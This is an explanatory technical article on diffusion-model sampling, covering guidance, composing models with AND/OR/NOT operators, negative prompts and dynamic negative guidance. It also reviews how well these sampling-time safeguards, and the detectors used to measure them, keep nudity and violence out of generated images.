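# Making diffusion models safer by combining models during sampling

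## How diffusion models generate and how their sampling can be changed

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new images, video clips or other data resembling its training data. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a finished output remains. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, works this way, and its competitor Flux works the same way with small differences.

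Diffusion models are often trained on material that nobody wants them to reproduce, such as pornography, gore, private photographs and copyrighted artwork. Generation takes many steps, and the network makes a new prediction at each one, so whoever runs the model can alter the predictions along the way. One way to do this is composition, which combines the predictions of two or more models, or of one model under several prompts. Its best-known use is to make a picture fit its prompt. Researchers also use it as a safeguard, meaning any measure intended to stop a model from producing harmful output. Its appeal is that it leaves the base model, the pretrained network, unchanged.

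### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts from the easy direction, which is ruining a picture. Let x₀ be a clean image, written as a long list of pixel values, and let ε be a list of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a bell curve. The noisy image at step t is

xₜ = α x₀ + σ ε

where α falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, and σ sets the amount of noise. The network receives xₜ and t and outputs a prediction of ε. Training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared difference between the prediction and the actual noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, got high-quality images out of this recipe and connected it to an older technique called denoising score matching.

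That connection explains why predicting noise is enough to generate pictures. The score is the gradient ∇ log p(xₜ), where p(xₜ) is the probability of a noisy image at step t, and it points towards more probable noisy images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible noise prediction equals the score multiplied by −σ. A network that predicts noise well has therefore learned which direction leads to more plausible images at every noise level.

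The same prediction also yields an estimate of the clean image. Rearranging the equation above gives

estimated x₀ = (xₜ − σ × predicted noise) / α

and a result known as Tweedie's formula identifies this estimate, for an ideal network, as the average of all the clean images that could have led to xₜ, weighted by how likely each one is. A function that returns this average is called a denoiser.

The clean estimate is an average over possible clean pictures, so it may not match any of them. Suppose a clean pixel is either black (−1) or white (+1), with equal chances, and its noisy value is 0.5. With light noise (α = 0.8, σ = 0.6), the expected clean value is about 0.80, nearly white. With heavy noise (α = 0.28, σ = 0.96), it is about 0.15, a grey that no clean pixel has. In the early, noisy steps of generation, the clean estimate is therefore a blurred mixture of many possible pictures and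 gives little information to any safety check that uses it.

To generate, a program draws pure noise and repeats a short loop. It obtains the noise prediction, computes the clean estimate, and mixes that estimate with a smaller amount of noise to get the input for the next step. The original sampler put in fresh random noise each time. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, reused the predicted noise instead, which makes the path deterministic and gave high-quality samples 10 to 50 times faster. Either way the picture goes from coarse to fine, with the rough layout first and the detail later. (Stable Diffusion runs the loop on a compressed code for the image and decodes it at the end, but the arithmetic is the same.)

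Flux and many other recent systems are flow-based models. Their networks predict a velocity, the direction and speed of travel along a path between noise and data, and the sampler follows it. On the straight path that many of them use, the velocity is the difference between the expected noise and the expected clean image. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) puts diffusion and flow-based models into one notation and shows that the noise prediction, the clean estimate and the velocity are all rescaled and shifted versions of the score. A method that adds or subtracts scores therefore works for both kinds of model once its coefficients are changed. It does not apply directly to text, because text is discrete and there is no gradient to take. Diffusion models for text learn ratios of probabilities instead.

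### Guidance

Guidance means changing the prediction at each step to push the sample towards something or away from it. The basic formula comes from Bayes' rule. Let c be a condition, such as the label "dog" or a written prompt. Then

p(xₜ | c) = p(xₜ) × p(c | xₜ) / p(c)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to xₜ removes p(c), which does not depend on the image, and leaves

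∇ log p(xₜ | c) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

The first term on the right is the score of an unconditional model. The second is the gradient of a classifier, a network that estimates how likely the label is for a given noisy image. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) built classifier guidance on this sum in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They trained a classifier, multiplied its gradient by a strength w, and added the result to the model's prediction at every step. Raising w makes images fit the label better but vary less.

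One drawback is that the classifier has to work on very noisy images, so an ordinary off-the-shelf one won't do. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, also worried that guidance might raise the usual quality scores partly by fooling the classifiers those scores rely on. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which makes a small change to an image that fools a classifier without altering what a person would see.

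Their way out was to rearrange the same equation. The classifier's gradient is the difference between two scores, one with the condition and one without. Putting that difference in the classifier's place, and converting scores to noise predictions, gives classifier-free guidance:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the result is the model's ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it extrapolates past that. (Ho and Salimans count from a different origin, so their w is one less than the w here.)

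For example, suppose a pixel has a noisy value of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), at a step where α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. Suppose also that the network predicts noise of 0.5 without a prompt and 0.2 with the prompt "a snowy field". The next step has less noise, with α = 0.96 and σ = 0.28.

| Strength w | Noise prediction | Estimated clean pixel | Pixel at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
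| 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.5 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.4 | 1.050 | 0.896 |

The prompt brightens the pixel, and guidance at strength 3 brightens it three times as much. This overshoots, giving a clean estimate of 1.05, which is beyond pure white. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in strongly guided images, as one would expect from this kind of overshoot. A negative w reverses the push, which is called negative guidance. At w = −1, the noise prediction becomes 0.8 and the clean estimate drops to 0.15, away from snow. Much of the safety work builds on negative guidance.

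Ho and Salimans measured the effect of guidance strength, w, on images generated at 64 × 64 pixels by models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, and the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images with confidence. FID improved from 1.8 at w = 1 to 1.55 at w = 1.1, then worsened to 12.6 at w = 2 and 26.2 at w = 5. The Inception score rose from 54 to 260 over the same range. A slight increase in w therefore improved both scores, while larger increases made the images more recognisable but less varied.

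The method also takes more computation, since each step needs two passes through the network. On 128 × 128 images, with the number of steps halved to make up for this, the method's best FID was 3.02, against 2.97 for classifier guidance. With the full 256 steps, its best FID was 2.43.

Instead of a classifier, guidance can use any function that rates the estimated clean image, as Lai and colleagues explain. The program computes the gradient of the rating with respect to the noisy image and adds it to the prediction. This allows an ordinary detector that was not trained on noisy images to guide sampling, but computing the gradient is slow because it requires backpropagating through the whole diffusion network.

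All these formulas describe a target distribution, roughly p(xₜ) · p(c | xₜ)ʷ. The usual samplers only approximate it, because multiplying distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise to each distribution and then multiplying.

### One network, two models

Classifier-free guidance normally uses a single network. During training, Ho and Salimans replaced the label with a blank token at random, in 10 or 20 percent of cases, so the same weights learned to predict both with and without a condition. (Blanking half the labels gave worse results.)

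This can still be called a composition of two models. In probability theory, a generative model is a distribution over outputs, and a network with the prompt "a dog" defines a different distribution from the same network with a blank prompt. The guidance formula combines two predictions in the same way whether they come from one set of weights or two. Dai and Du likewise count either a separately trained model or one conditional model under one condition as a component of a composition.

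Where the predictions come from still matters a lot for safety. A composition of prompts draws only on what one network has learned. If what it has learned about "violence" covers battle scenes but not a bruised face, subtracting the prediction for "violence" will probably not remove the bruises. A second network with different weights can add different knowledge, for instance because its training data never included a particular copyrighted picture. Dai and Du describe an example from video generation, in which a small model trained on specialised clips steers a large text-to-video model through the small model's score alone, without changing the large model's weights.

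Combining two separate networks is more demanding. Both must accept the same noisy input at the same noise level, and they must either fit in memory together or be loaded in turn. Dai and Du also point out that separately trained components have no common scale, so someone must choose their weights in the sum when the model runs.

### Where a safeguard can sit

The earliest place to make a model safer is its training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested how much filtering achieves by repeatedly training the same text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They generated 10,000 images from each model, 90 percent of them from prompts written to provoke unsafe content. With 9.6 percent unsafe training images, 26.4 percent of the outputs were unsafe. With no unsafe training images, 16.6 percent still were. Removing every image that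 any of four automatic judges flagged lowered this only to 13.6 percent, which suggests that the model can assemble unsafe pictures out of harmless parts. On ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of the outputs were unsafe for all the models.

A developer can also change the model's weights after training. Concept erasure, for example, changes them so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. According to *When Safety Collides* (2026), such editing can also lower image quality on harmless prompts. Another option is to change the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Friedrich and colleagues lowered their figure from 16.6 percent to 9.6 percent by training with an encoder built for safety.

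Other safeguards leave the generator unchanged. A prompt filter blocks or rewrites a request before generation starts, and an output filter checks the finished image. Both take little compute, but *When Safety Collides* notes that adversarial prompts, worded to slip past a filter, get through both. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) points out that an output filter doesn't change the distribution of images the model generates, so it gives little protection once someone has direct access to the model.

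Guidance and composition are applied in the sampling loop, which lies between the two ends. A safeguard there needs no retraining, and its operator can change its strength for each request. Unlike a prompt filter, it acts on the image itself, and it can redirect the image instead of discarding it as an output filter would.

How well these safeguards work depends on who runs the model. A company that offers image generation through a website controls the prompt filter, the sampling loop and the output filter. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify; Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen-Image all have open-weight versions. Users run the sampling loop for these models on their own machines and can delete the safeguard from its code. Friedrich and colleagues regard measures taken during training as more durable for that reason, although fine-tuning can weaken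 those too. When they fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of entirely safe pictures, the share of its images that were unsafe rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent.

### Measuring safety and quality

The most common safety metric is the attack success rate, the share of prompts written to elicit unsafe content that succeed. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It takes five public sets of such prompts, generates one image per prompt for each random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), and checks every image with NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. An image counts as a failure if NudeNet's confidence is at least 0.50 for any listed part.

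That threshold varies between papers. *SHIFT* (2026) uses 0.6, *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses 0.7, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to offset false alarms. Of these three, only *SHIFT* would count a detection at 0.65 as nudity. The lists of body parts also differ: *SHIFT* includes feet, armpits and bellies, while *Beyond the Safety Tax* counts only genitalia, breasts and buttocks. Attack success rates from two papers are therefore seldom comparable unless someone has run both methods through the same test.

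The detectors also make plain mistakes. *TEA* (2026) examined Flux images that NudeNet had counted as successful attacks and found that the people in them were clothed. NudeNet had flagged their shoulders, midriffs and upper chests. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a manual check of a nudity detector on images picked for their clear cues, which found missed body parts as well as false detections. For broader kinds of harm, the judges differ on what counts as unsafe. The four that Friedrich and colleagues used rated between 9.2 and 19.3 percent of the same images as unsafe, though they largely agreed on which models were worse.

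A subtler problem arises when the same detector both steers the sampling and grades the result. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) calls this a circular dependency and uses other models as judges. Ho and Salimans had the same worry, that an image may satisfy the classifier without being what the classifier is supposed to recognise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that one erasure method went from 227 failures in 4,000 images to 18, with both counts made by the detector that had guided its training. The paper labels that result a diagnostic and uses a different detector for its main experiment. Its tables also show that testing with too few seeds can understate failures. RECELER, an existing erasure method, failed on 3.5 percent of images with one seed per prompt and on 6.3 percent with twenty.

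Researchers report image quality alongside safety, usually on harmless captions, because a model that answered every prompt with a grey square would have an attack success rate of zero. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a network trained to place images and their captions close together in one space, and the score is the similarity between the positions of the image and the prompt, so higher is better. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A standard image-recognition network converts each image into a list of features, and FID measures how much the two sets differ in the averages of those features and in how the features vary together.

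FID and the CLIP score do not measure safety. Across Friedrich and colleagues' seven main training runs, the share of unsafe images ranged from 16.6 to 26.4 percent, while FID stayed between 26.3 and 28.1 and the CLIP score barely changed. FID also depends heavily on the real images it is computed against. One of their models scored 27.9 against a standard set of photographs and 4.6 against its own training images, so an FID means little unless the reference set is also reported.

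## Composable Diffusion: adding and subtracting concepts

Classifier-free guidance handles one prompt at a time. A safeguard needs at least one more prompt, describing what should stay out of the image, so it also needs a rule for combining prompts. The usual rule, which predates Stable Diffusion, treats each concept as a probability distribution over images and uses multiplication for AND, addition for OR and division for NOT.

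### Operators from energy-based models

An energy-based model is a neural network that gives each image a single number, its energy, with lower numbers for more probable images. The exact relation is p(x) ∝ e^(−E(x)), where ∝ means "proportional to". Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, trained a separate model for each concept, such as smiling or black hair, and combined them with three operators:

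- c₁ AND c₂ multiplies the distributions, p(x | c₁) × p(x | c₂), which is the same as adding the energies. An image has to be probable under both.
- c₁ OR c₂ adds the distributions, so an image has to be probable under only one of them.
- c₂ AND NOT c₁ divides, p(x | c₂) / p(x | c₁)^α. This favours images that fit c₂ and are improbable under c₁, and α sets the strength of the negation.

To generate an image, their program starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, looks much like diffusion sampling.

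Composable Diffusion tested the operators on rendered scenes with one main object, using classifiers to check its position and colour. With the position model alone, the object had a given colour in 20 percent of images. Adding NOT that colour reduced this to 9.6 percent, but the share of correct positions also fell, from 98 to 87 percent. Negation worked far better when four colours were ruled out at once, with the fifth then appearing in 98.2 percent of images. But the scenes had a short, complete list of alternatives, and nobody can write such a list for harmful images.

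Du and colleagues always paired NOT with a second concept. A request for "not red" doesn't specify what the picture should show, and without a second concept their models produced chaotic textures. These textures satisfy the request, since they contain nothing red that a person would recognise.

### The same operators for diffusion models

Energy-based models are unstable to train and hard to scale up. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a diffusion model's noise prediction plays the same role as the gradient of an energy, so a diffusion sampler can add predictions where the older method added energies.

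Their derivation of AND assumes that the concepts are independent of each other once the image is fixed. Then

p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) × p(c₁ | x) × … × p(cₙ | x)

and Bayes' rule replaces each p(cᵢ | x) with p(x | cᵢ) / p(x). Taking logarithms and gradients gives

AND: prediction without prompt + the sum over i of wᵢ × (prediction with cᵢ − prediction without prompt)

With a single concept this is classifier-free guidance. For NOT, let c be the wanted concept and u the unwanted one. The target is p(x) × p(x | c) / p(x | u), which gives

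NOT: prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with c − prediction with u)

Each added prompt requires one more pass through the network at every step, so this NOT needs three passes per step. It is closely related to the negative prompts in common image software.

Liu and colleagues trained small models on images with one label each, then asked them for images combining up to three concepts. In the position test, the label was the location of one object in a rendered scene. In the relation test, it was a description such as "a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder", and in the face test it was smiling, glasses or gender. A classifier checked 5,000 generated images per setting. The table gives the percentage of images that contained every requested concept, with FID in brackets. LACE is an older method that uses classifiers to steer a different kind of image generator.

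| Test | Method | One concept | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Composable Diffusion | 86.4 (29.3) | 59.2 (15.9) | 31.4 (10.5) |
| Positions | Energy-based model | 70.5 (78.6) | 28.2 (65.5) | 7.3 (58.3) |
| Relations | Composable Diffusion | 60.4 (29.1) | 21.8 (29.8) | 2.8 (26.1) |
| Relations | Energy-based model | 78.1 (44.4) | 24.2 (55.9) | 4.3 (58.7) |
| Faces | Composable Diffusion | 99.3 (18.7) | 92.7 (17.2) | 68.9 (17.0) |
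| Faces | LACE | 97.6 (28.2) | 95.7 (36.2) | 80.9 (34.6) |

Composable Diffusion produced more realistic images throughout, but it was the more accurate method only for positions and single face attributes. Accuracy dropped steeply with each added concept, and combining three relations almost never worked.

The table provides little evidence about safety, because the paper demonstrates the NOT operator only on faces. Each face label had just two values, so "not male" meant "female". The accuracy figures also don't separate negation from conjunction.

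Liu and colleagues also combined prompts for GLIDE, a text-to-image model from OpenAI, but it could not add "a person" to a scene because OpenAI had trained it to avoid generating people. Subtraction is also limited to what the network has learned. When the researchers combined "a dog" with "the sky", they got a dog-shaped cloud. The formula requires an image to fit each prompt separately but does not specify how the prompts relate. This makes it less suited as a safeguard when the harm comes from how harmless things are combined.

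Liu and colleagues also had limited success when they combined diffusion models trained on different datasets. Their positive results all come from one network under several conditions.

### Why NOT has to be weak or anchored

One-dimensional bell curves show what the operators do. Suppose x is an image with a single pixel, and N(m, v) is the bell curve with mean m and variance v. Its score at x is (m − x) / v, which pulls x towards the mean more strongly the further away it is. Multiplying distributions adds their scores, and dividing subtracts them.

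| Operation | Combined score at x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) × N(2, 1) | 2 − 2x | N(1, 1/2) |
| N(0, 1) / √N(1, 1) | −(x + 1) / 2 | N(−1, 2) |
| N(0, 1) / N(1, 1) | −1 | no valid distribution |
| N(0, 1) × N(−1, 1) / N(1, 1) | −(x + 2) | N(−2, 1) |

The first row shows AND. The product sits halfway between the two curves and is narrower than either, because few values are probable under both.

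The second row shows the NOT operation at half strength (α = 0.5), with N(0, 1) as the base model and N(1, 1) as the unwanted concept. The curve moves away from the concept and widens. The chance of a value between 0 and 2, within one standard deviation of the concept's centre, falls from 48 to 22 percent, but the chance of a value above 3 rises from 0.13 to 0.23 percent. Values above 3 are improbable under both the base model and the unwanted concept, and dividing by the concept's probability makes them more likely, however strange they are.

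At full strength (third row), the score is −1 everywhere, so every sample drifts left at the same rate indefinitely. The corresponding density would be proportional to e^(−x), which grows without limit towards the left, so no constant can make its total probability equal 1. Du and colleagues gave the same reason for their chaotic textures.

The narrower the unwanted concept, the weaker NOT has to be. If both distributions are bell curves, α must stay below the concept's variance divided by the base model's variance. A concept such as a bleeding wound covers far fewer images than the base model can draw. If its variance were a tenth of the base model's, α would have to be below 0.1. Du and colleagues set α to 0.01.

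Another solution, which Composable Diffusion's NOT uses, is to pair the negation with a wanted concept, as in the last row. The wanted curve N(−1, 1) restores the pull that the division removed, so the result is a proper distribution even at full strength.

Even with anchoring, samples can end up far from anything the base model would produce. Liu and colleagues' formula multiplies both the wanted and the unwanted prediction by w, so with these curves the result is N(−2w, 1), which has a mean of −10 at w = 5. If the unwanted concept is narrower than the wanted one, say N(1, 1/2), the combined score at w = 1 is −3 everywhere and the samples drift away again.

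### Why summed scores miss their target

The calculations so far concern clean images, but at each denoising step the sampler needs the score of the target distribution with noise added. Composable Diffusion instead uses the sum of the scores of the separate distributions, each with noise added.

The product in the first row of the table shows the difference. Multiplying the curves gives N(1, 1/2), and then adding noise of variance 1 gives N(1, 1.5). Adding the noise first turns the two curves into N(0, 2) and N(2, 2), whose product is N(1, 1). At x = 3 the correct score is −1.33 and the summed score is −2, so the pull towards the middle is 1.5 times as strong as it should be. For the half-strength NOT, the correct noisy distribution is N(−1, 3) but the summed scores describe N(−1, 4), so the pull is too weak.

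These errors build up over the steps. The product example can be solved exactly for the usual noise schedule, in which the image fades as the noise grows. The samples should have a variance of 1/2. The original sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, gives them a variance of 1/3, and the deterministic sampler puts practically all of them at the single value 1. Both samplers get the average right but produce too little variation.

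*Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues, 2026) explains that addition does not have this problem. Adding noise to a mixture of two distributions gives the same result as mixing the two noisy distributions, so combining noisy distributions this way is exact for OR, unlike for AND.

Classifier-free guidance misses its target for the same reason. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact formula for what it produces with a deterministic sampler. Let p be the distribution with the prompt and q the one without. The expected result is p^w × q^(1−w), and the actual result is that product multiplied by

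exp(−½ w(w − 1) × D)

Here D is the squared difference between the two scores, added up along the path that leads to the image, with more weight where the process adds noise faster. The factor equals 1 at w = 0 and w = 1, and it has no effect when D is the same for every image. For negative w, the range that safeguards use, w(w − 1) is positive, so images whose paths cross regions where the two scores differ are rarer than the product formula implies. An operator who sets a negative strength therefore can't use the product formula to calculate how rare the unwanted content will become.

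### Repairs and their costs

Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* that the sampler is at fault, not the models. At each noise level, the summed scores are the correct scores for the product of the noisy distributions, and this product becomes the intended target as the noise shrinks to zero. However, the ordinary denoising step does not correctly move samples from one of these distributions to the next.

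Du, Durkan and colleagues fix this by taking extra steps at every noise level using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of random walks that settle into a chosen distribution. The simplest version is Langevin dynamics, which a programmer can approximate by repeating the usual denoising step without lowering the noise. A more accurate version proposes a move, compares the probabilities before and after, and sometimes rejects the move. Ordinary diffusion models don't provide the probabilities needed for this comparison, so they trained diffusion models that output an energy, which also makes it possible to combine concepts with OR.

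In a two-dimensional test of AND, they measured the average log-probability of the samples under the true product, where higher is better. Summing the scores alone gave −6.5, adding Langevin steps raised this to 1.8, and the best energy-based version reached 2.7. An ordinary sampler with as many steps as the MCMC versions got only −2.9, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

They also trained models on scenes labelled with the position of one cube, then asked for five cubes at once. Composable Diffusion's sampler placed all five correctly in 57 percent of images, and the best MCMC version did so in 73 percent. The largest gain was in classifier guidance on ImageNet. With the same diffusion network, the share of images that a classifier assigned to the requested class rose from 19 to 90 percent.

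MCMC sampling can take five times as long as ordinary sampling, and the energy version also doubles memory use and computation. The method fails when the distributions being multiplied do not overlap, meaning that no image is reasonably probable under both models.

Most pretrained models do not output energies. *The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) introduces SuperDiff, which instead estimates the sample's probability under each model during sampling. At each denoising step, the sample's log-probability under a model changes by an amount that depends on the step and the model's score. Sampling already computes both, so SuperDiff can keep a running total for every model without extra passes through the network.

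For OR, SuperDiff averages the models' scores, weighting each model by its share of the total probability at the current point. For AND, it chooses the weights so that the log-probability changes by the same amount under every model. The finished image is then about equally probable under all of them. This target differs from the product, because an image can be equally probable under two models without being very probable under either.

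The OR test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two models, each trained on five of the classes, scored FIDs of 14.0 and 13.1 alone. Combined with OR, they scored 4.4, against 6.0 for one model trained on all ten classes. Picking one of the two models at random for each image scored 4.3, so OR adds little here. With random noise added at each sampling step, the single model was slightly better than the combination, at 3.5 against 4.0.

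The paper tested AND by asking Stable Diffusion to blend 20 pairs of concepts, such as a sunflower and a lemon, with each pair in one image. A question-answering model rated how well the image showed each concept. The average rating for the weaker concept of the pair was 39.9 with SuperDiff, 32.5 with averaged scores and 27.6 with a single combined prompt. SuperDiff took about 209 seconds per image, compared with 1,082 seconds when using an older way of estimating the probabilities.

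In *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) leave the summed scores unchanged and correct the samples instead. They generate a batch of images together and give each one a weight, which they update as they remove the noise. At every step within a chosen interval, they resample the batch, copying images with high weights and dropping those with low weights.

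For a plain product of two models, the weight grows when the two scores point the same way and shrinks when they oppose each other. In the bell-curve example, the scores of N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) oppose each other between 0 and 2 and point the same way outside that range. Samples near the middle lose weight and samples farther out gain it, which restores the variety lost by summing the scores. For classifier-free guidance, the weight grows with the squared difference between the two scores. The same quantity appears, with the opposite sign, in Jiang and Ma's correction factor.

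They tried this on Stable Diffusion XL with eight difficult prompts, each asking for two objects in two different colours. The score for following the prompt rose from 0.16 to 0.27, but the test was small and the two methods ran at different guidance strengths. It also took a lot of computation. The program generated 64 images for every one it kept and had to discard the rest, because resampling had filled each batch with near-copies. A gentler version of the resampling kept some variety and scored 0.28, with about 16 distinct images out of 1,024.

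The method also suits drug design, where a molecule may have to bind to two proteins. Across 14 protein pairs, resampling raised the combined score for predicted binding from 68.1 to 75.5, while the diversity of the molecules fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

None of these three papers includes harmful content in its main experiments. They show that a sampler can get closer to a composed distribution, though with a tradeoff. They do not test whether this would keep more nudity or violence out of a model's images.

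### What an exact NOT would deliver

Even if one of these repairs made the sampler draw from exactly the distribution that the NOT formula describes, defining NOT as a division would make unwanted images rarer but not impossible. Every image that the base model can produce would still have some probability, because dividing one positive number by another never gives zero.

A different definition of NOT subtracts instead of dividing. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) and Koulischer and colleagues both start from the rule that the probability of "not c" is 1 − p(c | x). The target distribution is then

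p(x | not c) = (p(x) − p(c) × p(x | c)) / (1 − p(c))

This is always a valid distribution if the models' probabilities are consistent with each other, so it needs no small α and no anchor. Because it uses subtraction, it also survives the addition of noise. Its score is

score without prompt − r × (score with c − score without prompt), where r = p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))

This is negative guidance whose strength depends on the image. When the model assigns a 1 percent probability to the image showing the concept, r is 0.01 and the push is negligible. At 50 percent, r is 1, and at 99 percent, r is 99.

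Even here, each image keeps a share 1 − p(c | x) of its original probability, which is zero only if the model puts the chance that the image shows the concept at 1. Suppose 5 percent of a model's images show nudity, and the model puts the chance of nudity at 0.9 for each of them and at 0 for the rest. Perfect sampling would bring the 5 percent down to about 0.5 percent, or one image in 190. If the model instead put the chance at 0 for one of the nude images, that image would become slightly more common, since it would take up some of the probability that the others lost.

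Koulischer and colleagues measured the reduction on antibody sequences, using a diffusion model that generates strings of symbols. They steered it away from one family of genes at a time. The share of sequences that belonged to the forbidden family fell from 27.8 to 1.0 percent for common families, and from 3.2 to 1.6 percent for rare ones. One cause of such failures is that the estimate of p(c | x) changes only after the sequence has changed. A symbol that determines a sequence's family raises the estimate only once it is in place, and in the common type of text diffusion that fills in masked positions, a filled-in symbol never changes.

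## Negative prompts and guidance that adjusts its own strength

Text-to-image models handle the word "without" badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt for a nineteenth-century gentleman without a moustache, which almost always produces a moustache. Many image programs therefore have a second text box for a negative prompt, which lists what to leave out. Negative prompts are the everyday form of the NOT operator. They are also the easiest safeguard to set up, since whoever runs the program can enter "nudity, blood" once and apply it to every request.

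In the formula for classifier-free guidance, a negative prompt simply replaces the blank prompt:

guided prediction = prediction with negative prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction with negative prompt)

The sampler still makes two passes per step, so the negative prompt adds no computation, whereas Composable Diffusion's NOT does. At w = 5, the formula adds five times the wanted prediction and subtracts four times the unwanted one. Those weights stay the same at every step, whatever the picture shows.

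### Delay, cancellation and reverse activation

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied when a negative prompt takes effect, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 denoising steps. They examined the network's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word of a prompt is linked to each part of the image. The word "glasses" became linked to a woman's face within the first four steps when it was in the ordinary prompt, but only by the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The network computes a prediction for each prompt separately from the same noisy image, and the two are combined only by subtraction, so the negative prompt has no face to attend to until the ordinary prompt has produced one. Over ten pairs of prompts, the influence of negative nouns peaked around step 5, while that of adjectives such as "ugly" levelled off around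 step 10.

Ban and colleagues think that a negative prompt removes an object by neutralisation. The predictions for the positive and negative prompts both come to contain the object in the same place, and the subtraction cancels it. In one of their examples, the attention for "potted plant" reached the right spot between steps 4 and 7, and the plant disappeared. In another, it arrived at step 8, when the plant was almost complete, and only fine details changed.

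They also found that a negative prompt can make the model draw the very thing it was meant to remove, which they call reverse activation. In one case, the model drew glasses when "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps, but not when it had no negative prompt. They explain this using a plain background, such as an empty sky. Subtracting the shape of a tower from the sky leaves a tower-shaped mark, much as adding one would, and the model's prediction then starts to fill it in. Consecutive noise predictions are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.995 in the first 25 steps, so the tower keeps growing after the negative prompt is removed. A negative prompt that stays on keeps cancelling the tower, so the risk is greatest for a safeguard that pushes hard at the very start and then stops.

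To fix this, Ban and colleagues use the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. They generated images from 1,000 captions in each of six datasets, had OpenAI's GPT-4V name an object in each image, and tried to remove it. By GPT-4V's count, the shortened negative prompt removed 54 percent of the objects, and one that ran throughout removed 63 percent. (The paper's caption swaps these two figures, but its ratios fit only this order.) The shortened prompt removed fewer objects but kept the picture closer to the original in 83 percent of comparisons. Human judges put the removal rates higher, at 65 percent for the shortened prompt and 80 percent for the full-length one. Even the full-length prompt missed at least a fifth of the objects, even though they were harmless and no attacker was trying to keep them in the image.

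### Letting the odds set the strength

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues traced part of the problem with negative guidance to its constant strength. Ideally, negative guidance would push a sample hard when it is close to the unwanted concept and leave it alone otherwise. Reversing the concept's score does roughly the opposite, pushing hardest on images unrelated to it.

Their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), applies the subtractive form of NOT, whose strength is the odds p / (1 − p). Here p stands for p(c | xₜ), the probability that the current noisy image belongs to the unwanted concept c. The odds come from the gradient of log(1 − p), the term that this NOT adds to the score:

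∇ log(1 − p) = −∇p / (1 − p) = −[p / (1 − p)] × ∇ log p

The last factor, ∇ log p, is the ordinary guidance direction towards c. When the user gives a prompt, the prediction for that prompt replaces the prediction made without a prompt.

| Probability p | Odds p / (1 − p) | Odds if the estimate of p is 0.005 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 199 |

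When the negative prompt is unrelated, p is close to 0 and the guidance is almost zero. When p is close to 1, the guidance is already very strong, and an error of half a percentage point in p can double it.

Diffusion models don't output p, so the sampler has to estimate it. It starts from a guess and, after each step, compares the new noisy image x with two predictions of where x would land. One prediction, μ_c, comes from the model with the unwanted concept, and the other, μ, from the model without it:

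log p (new) = log p (old) − (‖x − μ_c‖² − ‖x − μ‖²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in that step. The estimate rises when x lands closer to μ_c. This needs no further passes through the network, but the evidence is lopsided. A model that knows only cats goes badly wrong on a picture of a truck, whereas a general model copes with both, so evidence against the concept arrives in large amounts and evidence for it in small ones. Koulischer and colleagues compensate by shrinking the differences and adding a small constant in the concept's favour. They also keep p between a minimum and a maximum. Someone has to choose all these values by hand, and the finished method no longer follows the exact formula.

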